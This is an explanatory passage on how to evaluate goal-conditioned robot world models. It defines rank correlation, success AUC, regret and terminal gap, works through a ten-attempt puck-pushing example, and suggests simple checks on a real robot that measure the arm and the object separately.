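**Rank correlation** compares the order of the outcomes under the two distances. With n outcomes and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ (rank of ℓᵢ − rank of dᵢ)² / (n(n² − 1))

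It is best to calculate the correlation between latent and true distance separately for each starting state and then average the results, as *DOCK* does. Pooling all the states can produce a high correlation just because some goals are far away by both measures, even if latent distance doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones in any one state.

**Success AUC** (also called AUROC) compares every successful outcome with every failed one:

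AUC = (pairs in which the success has the lower ℓ + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

The frozen-feature cost in the 108,000-candidate experiment had an AUC of 0.514, close to chance. AUC depends on the success threshold τ and is undefined for states where all outcomes succeed or all fail.

**Regret** measures the cost of trusting the latent distance for one choice:

regret = d of the outcome with the lowest ℓ − the lowest d available

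Regret can disagree with the rank correlation because a planner only needs the top of the ranking to be right. In *DOCK*'s kitchen tests with the arm hidden, averaging DINOv3 features over the object improved the correlation, but regret rose from 127 to 146 mm. With the trained DOCK cost function, the correlation was 0.92 and regret fell to 12 mm.

**Terminal gap** describes how badly an agent fails. Shen and colleagues define it in words, as the final distance relative to the success threshold, averaged over failed trials. One way to write it is

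gap = (1/|F|) · Σ (dᵢ − τ)/τ, summed over the set F of failed trials

A gap of 0.1 means the average failure was a near miss. LiND-JEPA had a slightly lower success rate than LeWorldModel in the near test on Push-T, but its failures ended closer to the goal.

The terminal gap can be misleading when reported alone because each agent's average covers only its own failures. An agent that fails on just the two hardest goals can have a larger gap than one that narrowly misses twenty easy ones, and an agent with no failures has no gap.

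Shen and colleagues also plotted latent distance against the length of the shortest path in TwoRoom. They divided the squared latent distance by its value at the start of each episode,

‖z_t − z_g‖² / ‖z_0 − z_g‖²

so that models with differently scaled embeddings fit on the same axes. The curves for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM flattened far from the goal, while LiND-JEPA's kept rising over a wider range. The images came from expert routes, however. Such a plot can miss the corners and walls where You and colleagues' agents got stuck, because an expert has no reason to go there.

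### A worked example with ten attempts

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts to push a puck to the same target. Each time, the hand starts 20 cm from its position in the goal image and the puck starts 15 cm from its target. The encoder gives the arm ten times the puck's weight:

latent distance = hand error + 0.1 × puck error

Latent success means a latent distance below 4. True success means the puck ends within 5 cm of its target.

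| Attempt | Hand error (cm) | Puck error (cm) | Latent distance | Latent success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 12.3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| 7 | 0 | 18 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 8 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 2 | 16 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
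| 10 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 | Yes | No |

The latent success rate is 9 of 10 and the true success rate is 3 of 10, but these rates alone don't determine the number of false matches. Here there are seven, and attempt 3 is a missed match because the puck arrived while the hand was elsewhere. If attempt 3 had failed and attempt 4 had succeeded, neither rate would change, but there would be only six false matches.

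| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hand and puck both within 5 cm | 2 of 10 |
| Average of hand and puck errors | 6.6 cm, down from 17.5 cm |
| Average puck error | 10.6 cm, down from 15 cm |
| Rank correlation of latent distance and puck error | −0.18 |
| Success AUC | 0.29 |
| Regret | 16 cm |
| Terminal gap | 1.8 times the threshold, or 8.9 cm beyond it |

The combined error is the most favorable of the true measures. It falls by 62%, mostly because the hand's average error drops from 20 to 2.6 cm. The puck's error falls by only 29%.

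The three successes and seven failures make 21 success-failure pairs. The success has the lower latent distance in six of them, so the AUC is 6/21 = 0.29. Regret is 16 cm because attempt 7, which has the lowest latent distance, left the puck 18 cm from its target, while attempt 1 left it 2 cm away.

Changing the latent threshold can make the latent and true success rates equal even when different attempts succeed. With a threshold of 2.3, only attempts 1, 7 and 8 count as latent successes, so both rates are 3 of 10, but only attempt 1 succeeds in both senses. Papers that report both rates should therefore also give the number of attempts in each combination of latent and true success or failure.

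Ten attempts are also too few for precise estimates. Three successes in ten are compatible with a long-run success rate from about 7% to 65%. Because the robot reduced the latent distance in nine of the attempts, those nine final values are close together and hard to rank. The correlation might look stronger over a wider range of outcomes, including ones from early in an attempt.

### What to measure on a real robot

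A real robot has no simulator state to consult, but several useful checks need little equipment.

Evaluations should measure the object and the arm separately. The robot can calculate its gripper's position from its joint angles if the arm is calibrated, so only the object needs an outside measurement. For the puck in RIG, a ruler was enough. Where a ruler is impractical, as with a door or a pile of cloth, a person can judge the result by eye, preferably without knowing which agent produced it.

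Four photos taken before training can show whether an agent will have an incentive to neglect the object. The robot moves its arm to the goal pose and then to another pose. In each pose, a person photographs the scene once with the object at its target and once with it elsewhere. The photo with both the arm and the object in place serves as the goal image, and the encoder is used to compute the latent distance from that image to each of the other three. If the photo with only the arm in place is closer to the goal than the photo with only the object in place, the agent has that incentive. This is a physical version of the test behind Sakib and colleagues' hand-to-object ratio. Repeating it for a handful of targets takes minutes and doesn't require a trained policy.

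Readers need to know the object's starting distance from the goal to tell whether a final error of 10 cm is progress. That starting distance is the error of an agent that never touches the object.

Wang and colleagues couldn't test ROLL on a physical robot because the pandemic disrupted access to their lab, but they showed that its method for isolating objects works on real images when it uses depth as well as colour. The centre of the isolated region could be used to track an object through every trial. Evaluation should use a separate detector from the one that supplies the reward, because an agent that has learned to exploit a detector's mistakes will also score well when that detector evaluates it.

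Alrasheed and colleagues applied their ranking test to 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm from the BridgeData V2 dataset. The test needs no object positions, because a later frame of the same recording serves as the target. None of the world models they trained ranked the recorded actions reliably for targets more than five steps ahead, and some failed even at one step. The released V-JEPA 2-AC model, tested on data unlike its training data, favoured the recorded actions one step ahead but was close to chance at ten.

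This last test is good at finding a cost function that stops working far from the goal, but it can miss one dominated by the arm. The recorded actions reproduce both the arm's and the object's movement, so a cost function that follows only the arm can still rank them first. The four photos can catch this problem because they separate the arm from the object.

Papers can also publish the final camera image of every trial next to its goal image and latent distance. A reader could then spot an untouched puck without any measurements.
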